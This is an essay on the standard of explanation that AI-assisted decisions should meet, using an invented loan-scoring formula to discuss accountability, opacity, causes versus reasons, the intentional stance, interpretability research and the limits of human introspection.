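# What Standard of Explanation AI Decisions Should Meet

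## What it means to answer for a decision

A standard of explanation is a requirement on people and organisations that make decisions about others. It sets out what their explanation must contain, how closely it must match what actually produced the decision, how detailed it must be, who must be able to use it, and what happens if it falls short. Courts have long applied such standards to judges and officials. Organisations that make decisions with the help of artificial intelligence (AI), mostly software that derives its own rules from records of past cases, now face the same demand. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (Busuioc, 2020) found public bodies using such software to direct police patrols, inform bail and sentencing, appraise teachers and assess benefit claims. Banks use it to grant or refuse credit. The decision subject, the person the decision is about, often learns little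 more than the outcome.

A decision of this kind commonly involves two organisations, the provider that builds the system and the deployer that uses it to make decisions. Sometimes they are the same company.

### A refused loan

Take an invented lender that decides on small loans with a single formula. For each applicant it computes a score, s:

s = 2 + 0.05 × income − 0.8 × missed payments − 0.03 × credit use

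Income is in thousands of euros, missed payments are a count, and credit use is the percentage of the applicant's existing credit limit already drawn. A second formula, 1/(1 + e^−s), turns the score s into an estimated chance of repayment between 0 and 1 (e is a constant, roughly 2.718). A score of zero gives a chance of one half, and higher scores give higher chances. The lender approves anyone whose estimated chance is at least 0.70, which corresponds to a score of about 0.85.

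One applicant has an income of 30,000 euros, has missed two payments and has drawn 60% of the limit.

| Item | Applicant's figure | Effect on s |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | – | +2.0 |
| Income (thousands of euros) | 30 | +1.5 |
| Missed payments | 2 | −1.6 |
| Credit use (%) | 60 | −1.8 |
| Score | | 0.1 |

A score of 0.1 gives an estimated chance of 0.525, and the lender refuses.

Anyone with a pocket calculator can check that result. Real systems are often far harder to read. The invented formula has four parameters, which are numbers that someone sets or a computer learns from data. PRAGMA, a family of banking models that *CADENCE* (2026) describes, has between 10 million and 1 billion. Its developers trained it on 24 billion events from the accounts of 26 million customers, then adapted it to credit scoring and other tasks. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (2025) presents nuFormer,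 a model of the same general type as those behind chatbots, which takes in a customer's transaction history, often hundreds of entries over many months. Its developers already use it in one market to predict who will default. The small formula is useful because it is simple and fully visible, so any remaining difficulty in explaining its refusals can't come from the mathematics.

### The actor and the forum

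People use the word "accountability" for almost anything they like in an institution, such as openness, fairness or good service. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, thought this made the word nearly useless for finding out whether anyone is in fact accountable, and proposed a narrower sense. In this sense, accountability is a relation between an actor, which must explain and justify what it did, and a forum, which may question and judge the actor. The forum's judgement may have consequences for the actor. A forum can be one person, such as a minister or a journalist, or a body such as a parliament, a court or an audit office.

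Giving an account has three stages, which Bovens calls informing, debating and judging. The actor first informs the forum about its procedures and results. The forum then questions the actor, and may doubt that the information is adequate or that the conduct was legitimate. Finally, the forum passes judgement by approving or condemning the conduct, blocking a decision or imposing a penalty.

Explanation enters at the informing stage, especially when something has gone wrong and data alone is not enough. The debate then tests it. Busuioc, who applies the scheme to AI, gives explanation its own phase after information, arguing that the chance to probe a decision's logic separates accountability from disclosure. In both versions, the explanation comes before the judgement and goes to someone who can challenge it.

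Bovens's definition excludes much of what is called accountability. If the lender publishes its formula on its website, that is transparency, which Bovens considers at most a precondition for accountability, because no particular forum has to scrutinise what an organisation publishes. If the lender sends each refused applicant a letter with the three figures from the table and a notice that it will not reply to questions, it has only informed them. Rules that a regulator sets for lenders in advance are a form of control rather than accountability, because accountability in Bovens's sense requires someone to defend past conduct.

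Scholars have argued over whether a forum must be able to punish the actor. Bovens sides with those who say the forum's judgement must be able to affect the actor, since otherwise the actor is only volunteering information. But he found "sanction" too strong a word, because ombudsmen in many countries get people redress without being able to formally punish anyone. His definition therefore requires only that the actor may face consequences, whether or not any follow. These may be fines, bad publicity or a superior's displeasure.

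By this test the refused applicant is a weak forum. An applicant can ask for an explanation, but the lender may ignore the request unless a law backs it, and the most an applicant can do alone to penalize the lender is borrow elsewhere. A court or a financial supervisor is a much stronger forum. Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union, but his definition can also apply to private bodies such as banks. It requires an obligation to give an account, which may be formal, informal or even self-imposed. Whether a private lender has such an obligation is a separate question, partly legal and partly moral.

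The actor who answers for a decision must be a person or an organisation, not the formula. Busuioc locates responsibility with the people who build, buy and use a system, and *Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) adds that AI systems lack the legal personhood that the role requires. That still leaves several candidates. An analyst estimated the weight of 0.8 on missed payments, a credit bureau reported that there were two, a manager settled on 0.70, and a software firm may have sold the lender the system. Political scientists call this the problem of many hands, because each person contributed something but nobody decided the case. Bovens describes several ways for a forum to deal with it. The forum can hold the organisation answerable as a single body, start with whoever is at the top, pick any member to answer for all, or try to apportion blame by individual contribution.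 Individual blame is the fairest of these but requires the most tracing. For explanations, treating the lender as one actor is the most practical, because the applicant can then write to one address and the lender has to gather the information from everyone involved.

Often an employee sees the score and makes the final decision. Busuioc points out that an explanation must then cover both how the software arrived at its output and what the employee did with it. One employee may approve every recommendation within seconds while another regularly overrules the software, and an account of the formula alone would not show which of them handled the file.

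### Opacity, and what people confuse with it

An organisation can explain a decision only as far as someone can follow how it was made. A decision process is opaque to a person who needs to follow how it works but cannot. The lender's formula is opaque to an applicant who has never seen it, but plain to the analyst who wrote it. Several obstacles can leave someone in the applicant's position, and it helps to distinguish them because removing one does not remove the others.

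When a system is secret, its owner could show how it works but chooses not to, usually citing trade secrets. Busuioc's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts have relied on to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and whose maker kept the source code secret. Journalists at ProPublica had to compare its predictions with what defendants later did before they could argue that it was biased against black defendants. The company disputed the finding, using a different definition of fairness. Such comparisons can expose a pattern across many people, but they don't explain any one defendant's score.

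If the lender prints its formula in the refusal letter, the formula is no longer secret, but an applicant who has never seen an expression like e^−s is hardly better off. The obstacle is then the reader's technical illiteracy rather than anything about the system. This problem extends well beyond the general public. Busuioc thinks it unlikely that a judge given a risk score can assess the assumptions and data behind it. A competent adviser or a better letter would help, but further disclosure would not.

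A model is too complex to understand when it has more parts than anyone, even an expert, can hold in mind, though each part may be intelligible on its own. Computer scientists cited by Busuioc describe the problem as one of hundreds or thousands of features that all contribute significantly to a prediction. Users then can't be expected to understand why the model made that prediction, even if they can inspect every weight. Some of this complexity is avoidable. COMPAS uses 137 features, but Busuioc reports research in which models with two or three predicted reoffending about as well.

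Some opacity remains even when the code is public, the reader is an engineer and the model is of modest size. Deep learning systems pass their input through many layers of simple computing units, and during training they form intermediate features that need not correspond to anything a human would recognise. In an image classifier, the early layers pick up edges and gradients, and later layers combine these into more elaborate patterns. When researchers visualise the inner layers, they see superimposed fragments rather than the recognisable parts of a cat, for example. This opacity is what people usually mean when they call AI a black box.

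Removing one obstacle may do little to remove another, as a recent dispute in Germany shows. In March 2026 SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit bureau, addressed complexity by introducing a score with 12 criteria instead of about 100, which consumers are supposed to be able to calculate themselves. In September, reporters from the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung found that the bureau also runs other scores, some of them more complex, including one for mortgages (Hesse, *Neuer Schufa-Score*, 2026). n-tv's *Bericht* (2026) calls these scores invisible to consumers. SCHUFA denies that it lacks transparency, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026), which also notes that businesses can get additional credit data on request. A consumer who understands all 12 criteria may therefore still not know which score a bank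 looked at.

### Three answers to one question

Suppose the applicant asks the invented lender, where nothing is secret or complex, "Why did you refuse me?" This question has three kinds of true answer, and much of the disagreement about explaining AI comes from people wanting different kinds.

The lender can say what caused the decision. The formula used the applicant's three figures to produce a score of 0.525, which is below the cutoff of 0.70. The formula's weights came from the records of past borrowers, and managers set the cutoff at a meeting. Even if this account is accurate and complete, the applicant could still reply that it doesn't show why anybody should treat such a person this way.

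The lender can instead give a motivating reason, the consideration on which the decider actually acted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the idea with a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. That the tax will reduce child obesity is a good reason for it. But a corrupt minister may introduce the same tax because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. His profits are then her motivating reason, whatever reason she gives publicly. Similarly, if human loan officers replaced the formula and judged the same file, one might refuse the loan because of missed payments and another because he disliked the applicant's accent, yet both could send the same letter.

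The motivating reason is harder to identify when the formula decides. The managers who chose 0.70 presumably did so to keep losses down, but that reason concerned applicants in general, and nobody at the lender considered this applicant. Whether the formula could have reasons of its own depends on whether it makes sense to attribute beliefs and desires to a formula, which philosophers dispute.

The remaining answer is a justifying reason (philosophers mostly say "normative reason"), which is a consideration that counts in favour of the decision, whether or not the decider acted on it. Two missed payments count in favour of refusing if they are a sign of trouble ahead, and a steady income counts against refusing. Such reasons can't simply be read off the formula, which adds up its terms and takes off 0.8 for every missed payment, whether the applicant was careless or in hospital. The Stanford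 Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that reasons may not combine by simple addition, and that the weight of one can vary with its context. A weight in a scoring formula records how a figure was associated with repayment among past borrowers, and showing that the figure is a fair ground for refusing the next one takes a further argument.

These answers can differ in ordinary cases. The officer who disliked accents had a justifying reason in the file but didn't act on it. Now suppose the file shows missed payments only because another bank made a bookkeeping error. An honest officer who refuses because of them has a motivating reason, and the false record and the officer's belief in it causally explain the refusal. But the missed payments cannot justify the refusal, since there were none. The encyclopedia's example is Othello, who kills Desdemona over an infidelity that never took place. The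 supposed infidelity motivates him, and his belief in it explains why he kills her, but nothing justifies the killing.

Lawyers also distinguish explaining a decision from justifying it. Yeung and Weller (2018), in *How is ‘transparency’ understood by legal scholars and the machine learning community?*, hold that an explanation is necessary but not sufficient to show that a decision was legally justified. The decision-maker must also have had the authority to decide and must have disregarded forbidden factors. A public official must also have followed the required procedure and reached a result within the limits the law allows. A truthful explanation, such as "I refused because of your accent", can therefore show that a decision was unjustified.

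### The parts of a standard

If "explain yourself" can mean many things, a law or ethical code that demands an explanation has to settle several questions, and it may be strict on some and lax on others.

A standard of explanation has to settle whether the lender owes causes, motivating reasons, justifying reasons or some mixture, and which facts have to appear. To decide this, *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) starts from what a reader needs to do with the record of a decision, which is to understand it, see its limits, work it out again and challenge it. An item is needed only if leaving it out would stop the reader from doing one of these things. However, different purposes call for different content. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) separates information that helps people do better next time from information that helps them get a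 past decision revoked.

Organisations can fail to meet even modest requirements to explain their decisions. Brandes looked at 25 statements of reasons that online platforms had filed in a European Union database after restricting content or accounts. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule. The figure is rough, because the sample is small and a language model did the coding, with Brandes checking its grades, but it shows that an organisation can file a statement of reasons that omits the central reason.

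Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the decision, regardless of how plausible it sounds. Brandes calls this "fidelity" and separates it from three other qualities of a record: whether it has the right form, whether it is specific enough to use, and whether the decision was right. Software can check only the form. In tests on invented records, an automatic format check caught every missing field but accepted a record whose fields for the rule, scope and route of challenge were all blank. A false record passed every check Brandes devised. Someone has to look at evidence outside a record to find out whether it is true.

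Not everyone thinks that accountability needs faithfulness. Nguyen and colleagues, who study the reasons language models give for their actions, argue that a forum judges the explanation it receives and not inner processes it cannot observe, so even a rationale made up afterwards is useful evidence for an audit. This is a fair description of what forums have to go on, but the debating stage exists so that the forum can challenge what the actor has told it. If the officer who dislikes accents writes "two missed payments", and nobody can find out otherwise, the forum will debate a reason that was not the real one. How much faithfulness to demand is open to argument, but if none is demanded, the debate will serve little purpose.

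An explanation's level of detail is separate from its faithfulness, though people often confuse the two. "Your credit history was too weak" is a vague but true account of the hypothetical refusal. Giving the three figures with their weights is more exact, and describing how the analyst estimated those weights adds more detail. A short explanation may be faithful, and added length may obscure the decisive point. An accurate explanation can also mislead by omission. For example, a letter that cites only the missed payments leaves out that the applicant's credit use lowered the score even more.

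The right amount of detail depends on the audience. Yeung and Weller borrow a test from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who holds that a good explanation is one its audience could understand if they wanted to, given who they are and how much effort can reasonably be expected of them. Raz adds that an account of laser radiation fit for university students is still an explanation when given to primary school children, but a bad one for them. So the lender can't meet every demand with one document. Its engineers need to find faults in the system, the applicant needs to know whether the refusal was accurate and fair, and a supervisor may want to know how the formula treats thousands of people. Bovens observed that officials likewise face many forums at once, each with its own questions and its own idea of responsible conduct.

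Last, a standard needs consequences both for a bad decision and for a good decision that is badly explained. For a bad explanation, the remedy might be a better one, a fresh decision by someone else, or a fine. Reversing the refusal makes less sense, since an applicant who is very unlikely to repay is still a bad risk even if the lender's letter was poor. But if the lender faces no consequence for a poor letter, it is not answerable to the applicant by Bovens's definition, and it has little reason to write a good one.

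## Explaining a decision by beliefs and desires

People usually explain what someone did by citing what that person believed and wanted. For example, we might say that a loan officer turned down an application because she believed the applicant would not repay and wanted to spare the bank a loss. Philosophers call this an intentional explanation, and it is the ordinary way of giving a motivating reason. A design-level explanation instead describes how a system is built and how its parts work together. The calculation behind the invented lender's refusal is an explanation of this kind. All software has a design, but to find out whether it can also have motivating reasons, we need to know what makes an intentional explanation true of a person.

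### When "why?" asks for a reason

Anscombe (1957) argues in *Intention* that someone acts intentionally when it makes sense to ask "Why?" and expect a reason for acting in reply. Suppose a bank employee marks a file "refused" and a colleague asks why. If he replies that he didn't know he had marked it, or that his arm twitched, he rejects the question. Something caused the mark, but he had no reason for making it. If he replies "for no particular reason", he accepts the question and answers that he had none. Anscombe counts that as a possible answer about an intentional action, though not one that always makes sense. It would be easy to understand from someone humming a tune, but hard to understand from someone who refused loans.

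Some true answers give a cause without giving a reason. One of her examples is a person who knocks a cup off a table because something startled him. He knows why he did it without investigating, but being startled did not count in favour of knocking it off.

The same action can also be intentional under one description and not under another. Anscombe imagines a man working a pump that supplies a house with poisoned water. He is at once moving his arm, pumping, filling the water supply and poisoning the household. If he knows about the poison but says he didn't care about it and was only doing his job, he has given a reason for pumping and none for poisoning. Anscombe then asks whether people can settle what their intentions are just by stating them. Similarly, a loan officer who refuses one applicant may also be refusing the sixth in a row from the same district. "Two missed payments" explains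 why she refused a risky loan, but it doesn't explain the run of six, which she may not have noticed. Anyone who demands an explanation therefore has to specify what they want explained.

This does not make intentions private. Frey (2023) stresses that, for Anscombe, other people can usually see what someone is trying to do, and can ask when they are unsure.

### Having a reason and acting on it

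Anscombe denied that a motive is a cause, and many philosophers of her time agreed. *Reasons, actions, and the will* recounts that they thought even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not cite the decision as a cause of the kneeling. Davidson's 1963 paper, reprinted in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), did the most to overturn this consensus.

On Davidson's account, someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind and believes that this action is of that kind. The attitude may be a desire, a moral principle, a sense of duty or a passing whim. He calls the pair of attitude and belief the primary reason. For example, a loan officer wants to avoid lending to people who will default, and believes that refusing a particular application is a way to do that.

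The attitude and the belief make the action reasonable from the agent's point of view, but they may not explain it, because someone can have one reason to do something and do it for another. In the earlier example, the officer who dislikes the applicant's accent also wants to avoid losses and can see the missed payments in the file. If he says he refused because of the missed payments, he is claiming more than that he had this reason and refused. Davidson argued that the best available account of this further claim is that the reason caused the action.

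Davidson's opponents objected that causes imply general laws, whereas one person's yielding to a threat implies nothing about what the next person will do. Davidson replied that a law must exist, but it need not use the words people use to describe the events. If a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's newspaper causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's, nobody looks for a law about newspaper pages. Similarly, an officer can truthfully cite two missed payments as her reason for a refusal without committing herself to refusing everyone who has missed two, since other considerations will vary from file to file. The lender's formula, by contrast, is an exact law from which anyone can predict every refusal, but it is unclear which part of it, if any, is a belief or a desire.

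Opponents also pointed out that people know their own reasons without gathering evidence, whereas they normally need evidence to learn about causes. Davidson agreed that people rarely need evidence about their own reasons, but thought they could still be mistaken. Someone who poisons a man may want both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way, and can be wrong about which desire led to the poisoning. If reasons are causes, then a person can sincerely give a reason that did not cause the action, which makes the explanation unfaithful. Psychologists have tested how often people make this kind of mistake.

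List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, gives a test for causes of this kind that also works for loan officers. A mental state makes the difference to an action if the person would not have acted without it and would still have acted with it in similar circumstances. The officer who dislikes accents would have refused the loan even without the missed payments, and would have approved it despite them if the applicant had a local accent, so "missed payments" fails both parts of the test. If an officer would refuse on either ground alone, the test gives the odd result that neither ground makes the difference by itself. An honest explanation in that case should mention both.

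Davidson's view became the standard one, but his argument for it is disputed. Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, thinks that several opponents have met Davidson's challenge, and instead defends the causal view by arguing that people often do what they have reason to do, which would be a remarkable coincidence if their reasons did not cause their actions. *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* objects that to explain why someone acts on one reason rather than another, the causal view needs the idea that some reasons move people more strongly than others, and its opponents can use that idea too. We can set a standard of explanation without settling this dispute, because both sides accept that having a reason differs from acting on it and can therefore make sense of a demand for the reason on which someone acted.

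### Three stances

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, approached beliefs by asking how people predict one another. He distinguished three strategies, which he called stances.

Taking the physical stance means predicting what a thing will do from its material and the laws of physics, as a cook does when she foresees what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. Someone taking the design stance ignores the material and assumes that the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. That prediction is useless if somebody has filled the clock with liquid helium, and one then has to predict from physics instead.

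Taking the intentional stance toward something means treating it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will do whatever serves its wants in light of its beliefs. This works on people almost all the time, and it also works on a chess computer. Most positions allow many legal moves, but perhaps half a dozen have any merit, and a good opponent will probably choose one of those.

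One worry is that explanations by beliefs and desires are too easy to give. Dennett considers the lectern in his lecture room. Suppose it believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. We would then predict, correctly, that it will stay put. Dennett doesn't count the lectern as a believer, because the intentional stance adds nothing to our ability to predict what it does. We already knew that it would do nothing, and chose its beliefs to fit. For Dennett, a believer is any system for whose behaviour the intentional stance yields many reliable predictions.

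A thermostat only just passes this test. We can say that it believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer. However, the same device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so little about it makes its "belief" a belief about temperature. Dennett imagines gradually adding an eye that can spot shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy its own fuel. Each addition makes it harder to think of anything else the thermostat's internal states could be about. He thinks there is no point at which it suddenly starts to have real beliefs, and that a thermostat and a person differ enormously, but only in degree.

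The lender's formula is much like the lectern, in that attributing beliefs and desires to it does little to help predict what it will do. One could say that the formula believes certain applicants will default and wants to avoid losses, and this would correctly predict that it refuses them. But the only way to find out which applicants it "believes" will default is to run the formula, which already gives the decision.

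Dennett insists that beliefs are more than a convenience for people who can't do the physics. He asks readers to imagine Martians who can calculate the path of every particle on Earth, and so can predict the exact finger movements of a stockbroker who phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians still miss something real unless they see that countless other movements, made by other people, would have affected the market in the same way. All of these movements are ways of ordering 500 shares. That pattern exists whether or not anyone describes it, and only talk of beliefs and desires captures it.

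The same pattern of behaviour can arise from quite different mechanisms. *Instrumentalism 2*, a set of Lancaster University lecture notes on Dennett, gives an example in which Mary is a person, Ruth has a copy of Mary's design, and Sally has a different design but simulates the same behaviour. All three count as the same intentional system. If each refused a loan, the same intentional explanation would be true of all of them, but it would reveal nothing about how Sally works. That may not matter in familiar cases, but it does in unfamiliar ones, because predicting a system in new situations requires further assumptions about what goes on inside it, as the LessWrong post *Grokking the intentional stance* points out.

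### What "the real reason" could be

When an applicant demands the real reason for a refusal, what there is to find depends on what beliefs are.

Strong realists think that having a belief is like having a virus. The officer either has it or doesn't, and in principle a complete examination of her brain would show which, even if she lied about it. A popular version of this view, the language of thought, adds that the brain stores beliefs in a code whose parts correspond roughly to the words of a sentence. For strong realists, the real reason for the refusal is a particular inner state that helped cause it. An explanation that names a different state is false, even if it fits everything the officer has ever done.

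Dennett thinks some version of the language of thought will probably turn out to be right, but he doesn't think his patterns depend on it. His realism is milder. When people contradict or deceive themselves, two interpretations may fit their behaviour equally well, and he holds that there is then no fact about which beliefs they have. An applicant who demands the real reason from an officer who contradicts or deceives himself may be asking for something that doesn't exist. This gives officers only a limited excuse, because Dennett considers radically different but equally good interpretations of a person a negligible problem in practice, and a refusal that looks ambiguous on its own may look much clearer beside the officer's other decisions. If he regularly approves applicants with local accents and worse records, the missed payments were not his reason for refusing.

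*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes the philosophers Patricia and Paul Churchland's view that "belief" and "desire" are crude terms from everyday psychology. It notes that some philosophers, the eliminativists, take the more radical position that science should discard these terms. If they are right, no loan officer has ever given the real reason for a refusal. A true explanation would have to use the terms of some future science of the brain, and every human decision-maker would breach a law that required one. Chalmers expects at least refined versions of these notions to survive, because it is hard to explain either people or AI systems without something like goals and models of the world. His answer seems good enough for legal purposes, since even an eliminativist judge would need some way to distinguish an officer who refused a loan out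 of worry about missed payments from one who refused it out of dislike for the applicant's accent.

### Lists of weighted factors

Some philosophers argue that software can already explain decisions the way people do. A judge explains a sentence by naming the considerations that counted, and perhaps how heavily. No one, including the judge, knows how her brain arrived at those weights. People subject to a decision mostly want to know how the various factors were weighed, and methods exist for extracting at least rough weights even from complicated models. A list of weighted factors would then effectively be an intentional explanation, and demanding more from a machine would be a double standard.

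In a typical example, a car insurer sets prices by predicting accidents. It might tell a customer that age and driving experience lowered the prediction a great deal, that keeping to the speed limit lowered it slightly, and that frequent night driving raised it. It might add that the customer would have qualified for the cheapest rate with no more than 10% of the driving at night. This explanation is brief, focuses on what matters, and tells the customer why they got this price rather than a lower one. People expect all of that from one another's explanations, and pages of technical detail would only make it harder to follow.

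The argument is right that a useful explanation can leave out most of the mechanism, but it is less clear that the list is an intentional explanation. For the invented refusal, the list would give the three figures and their effects on the score, and could pass for a loan officer's notes. Human reasons plausibly have strengths too, so the resemblance isn't just superficial. But Davidson, writing about weakness of will, separates two meanings of "strength". The reason that does most to cause an action need not be the one the person considers best, as when someone takes another drink against his own better judgement. The lender's list gives only causal strength, meaning how far each figure moved the score. An officer who cites missed payments normally also means that she considered them a good ground for refusing, and nothing in the formula corresponds to that judgement.

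If anyone made the judgement, it was the people who chose the inputs and the cutoff, or perhaps the organisation as a whole. List argues that corporations and other well-organised groups can be agents in their own right, and economists already explain firms as if they pursued profit. If so, the lender may have its own reason for refusing anyone below 0.70. The list of factors is best regarded as a short, readable design-level explanation. That may be all the applicant needs, but calling it an intentional explanation wrongly suggests that somebody weighed the applicant's case.

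### Where talk of belief falls short

Critics of the argument have put forward cases in which an intentional explanation omits what matters most, or isn't available at all.

In October 2018, Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed, killing 189 people. The aircraft had an automatic stability system that adjusted its angle in flight and relied heavily on a single sensor. When that sensor malfunctioned and sent a false reading, the system pushed the nose down. One could explain this by saying that the system believed the nose was too high and wanted to lower it. That explanation is true and makes the behaviour look sensible, but it omits the most important fact, that one faulty sensor was enough to bring down the aircraft. A system that compared several sensors could have arrived at the same "belief", but only after several of them had failed.

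Defenders of intentional explanation can reply that human errors need the same kind of supplement. Dennett says that a false belief calls for a special history, such as an illusion or a lie, and a broken sensor would be such a history. This helps a little, but it doesn't explain why the system had no protection against a broken sensor. An investigator has to study the design to find that out. She will then want an intentional explanation of the engineers' and managers' choices, including what they believed about that sensor and what they were trying to achieve when they relied on it.

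Human behaviour sometimes needs a design-level explanation too. Some people with a neurological disorder swear at others involuntarily. An observer who attributed this to a desire to insult people would predict the swearing fairly well, but no better than someone who knew the diagnosis, so by Dennett's test the desire adds nothing. Anscombe's "Why?" does not apply either, because the swearing is involuntary. Whether an intentional explanation fits therefore depends on the behaviour, not on whether a person or a machine produced it. However, engineers can inspect and change a program far more easily than doctors can a brain, which bears on whether machines should meet a higher standard.

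The most difficult case is what the critics call a "proper black box". Imagine a neural network that looks at a picture and decides whether there is a dog in it. Its inputs are 1,200 numbers, x₁ to x₁₂₀₀, each giving the colour of one pixel. During training the network has come to depend on combinations of these, and one decisive combination is

x₁⁷ × 1/x₂³ × x₄ × ∛x₅

If the four pixel values are 1, 2, 8 and 27, this comes to 3. Raising x₁ from 1 to 2 makes it 384, while raising x₂ from 2 to 4 makes it 0.375. Anyone can do the arithmetic, but the result doesn't correspond to any human concept, such as an ear, a tail or even an edge. Perhaps the network would have answered "dog" if the second pixel had been blue. To explain this intentionally, one would have to say that the network believes the colour of that pixel makes a difference to whether a dog is present. But in the next picture the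 same pixel may make no difference, and a belief that doesn't help to predict what the network does next fails Dennett's condition. The critics conclude that such systems have only design-level explanations. Other methods can produce an approximation in familiar terms, but nobody can be sure that it matches what the network computed.

This conclusion is slightly too strong. If the network is accurate, we can predict its answers very well by assuming that "it can tell when there is a dog in the picture", without knowing anything about its design. But this explanation only restates the answers. It gives no reason for any of them, and it doesn't help when the network mistakes a cat for a dog. The corresponding explanation for a similar credit model would be that it "thought" the applicant was a bad risk, which the applicant already knew from the refusal.

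### Finding out what a model believes

A black-box AI system may become easier to interpret as researchers learn more about it, so it is worth asking what evidence would show that it believes something.

List starts from the intentional stance but interprets it in a more realist way. He thinks that successfully explaining a system by beliefs and goals is evidence that it is an agent, but doesn't make it one. Similarly, a driving licence is evidence that its holder can drive, but doesn't give them the ability. He would not attribute choice to a thermostat or a simple chess program, because a mechanical explanation works just as well. He thinks agency is a serious possibility in systems too complex to explain mechanically in practice.

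Sceptics reply that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, may answer inconsistently when users reword a question, which one wouldn't expect from something with stable beliefs. List accepts the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann's answer that whether these models have beliefs is largely an empirical matter, because although training rewards them only for predicting text, an accurate internal picture of the world may be a good way to do that. List thinks that even a system that passed all his tests for free will would not be morally responsible unless it also had a capacity for moral thought.

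Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose to measure how far a system behaves as if it had intentions, without asking whether it has a mind. Evaluators would score it from 0 to 4 on each of five qualities:

- purpose, or behaviour directed at a stable goal
- foresight about consequences
- volition, which here means starting actions that nobody asked for
- commitment to a plan over time
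- coherence between means and ends

The average places a system at one of five levels, the highest of which starts at 3.6. A hypothetical assistant that drafts and revises contracts with little supervision scores about 3.0, one level below the top. This is still a proposal, nobody has validated the scores, and a system might behave differently when tested. A high score would show that a system acts like an agent, but not which belief led to a particular decision.

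List suggests that the wish for explainable AI is a reason to build systems with stable states that resemble beliefs and goals, because people find such systems easier to understand. But Chiappetta and Mahari want developers to limit memory, planning and independent action where the risks call for it, since responsibility becomes harder to trace as systems act more on their own. For credit decisions, their caution seems the better guide, because a lender can predict repayment without a system that pursues goals, and a simpler model may be easier to explain.

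Chalmers asks, more specifically, which beliefs and goals a given system has. Researchers can already detect some of the concepts active inside a model, but he points out that this is not enough to identify its beliefs and goals. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even knowing the whole statement would not be enough, because a system can represent the same statement as a belief, a goal or a mere supposition.

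To establish what an internal state is about, Chalmers draws on two ideas from the philosophy of mind. The first is information, by which a state is about cats if it reliably occurs in response to cats. The second is use, by which a state is about cats if it leads to behaviour directed at cats. Most philosophers doubt that either is sufficient alone, and the best experiments combine them. In one he describes, researchers trained a network to play the board game Othello. They then trained a probe, a small separate program, to tell from the network's internal activity whether a particular square held a black or a white piece. The probe's success was evidence that the activity carried this information, but the network might not have used it to choose moves. So the researchers altered the activity to match a white piece where there was a black one, and the network began to make moves that suited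 a white piece.

Other experiments show how fragile such "beliefs" can be. Researchers found the part of a language model that was most important for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and changed it so that the model answered "Rome". The model then also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, which looks like a change of belief. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed that the tower was in Rome would be unlikely to make that mistake.

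There has also been some progress on features that match no human concept. A technique called a sparse auto-encoder re-describes a network's activity as a very large number of separate units, few of which are active at once. Researchers applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, using 34 million units with around 100 active at a time. Just under half of the units seemed to have a recognisable meaning, although Claude itself did the interpreting. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model kept bringing up the bridge. So an unreadable combination of numbers may sometimes break down into readable parts, but most of the readable units stood for concepts rather than complete beliefs.

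Chalmers's long-term aim is a "thought log", a running record of everything relevant that a system believes and wants. An ideal log would also link each belief or goal to the earlier ones that played a substantial part in producing it. For a loan decision, those links would record Davidson's "because". Chalmers expects the work to take decades, and found in 2025 that no broad and reliable technique existed yet.

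Probes work best on belief-like states and are weaker at identifying goals. Chalmers distinguishes between a system believing that lenders often deny loans to members of some group and having this as a goal. A probe might show that a credit model represents an applicant's ethnic origin without showing what the model does with that information. To find out, researchers would have to intervene as they did with the Othello network, changing only that representation and checking whether the model's score changes.

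## How well people can explain their own decisions

No one records a loan officer's thoughts as she makes a decision, so when an applicant asks why a loan was refused, she has to supply the reason herself. People generally assume she can do this by introspection, or attending to her own mind. But under one common condition set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, introspection covers only what is in a person's mind now or was there a moment ago, so an officer who writes letters on Friday about decisions she made on Monday is relying on memory or guessing.

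The officer's explanation can fall short in three ways that people tend to lump together. She may not know how her brain turned the file into a decision, but that is true of everyone and mostly harmless. She may sincerely give a false account of why she refused, which psychologists call confabulation. This is more troubling because she doesn't notice it. Or she may know the real reason and hide it.

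### Influences that people miss

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) makes the classic case against self-explanation. It notes that people can give their mother's maiden name at once but can't say how they retrieved it. It then argues that people are often just as ignorant of what influenced their judgements and choices, and don't realise it because plausible answers come so easily.

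Nisbett and Wilson ran one experiment in a shop, presenting it as a consumer survey. They asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, yet people chose the one furthest to the right almost four times as often as the one furthest to the left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When asked directly whether it had mattered, virtually everyone said no, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer. Position also affected the choices of 378 people who compared four different nightgowns.

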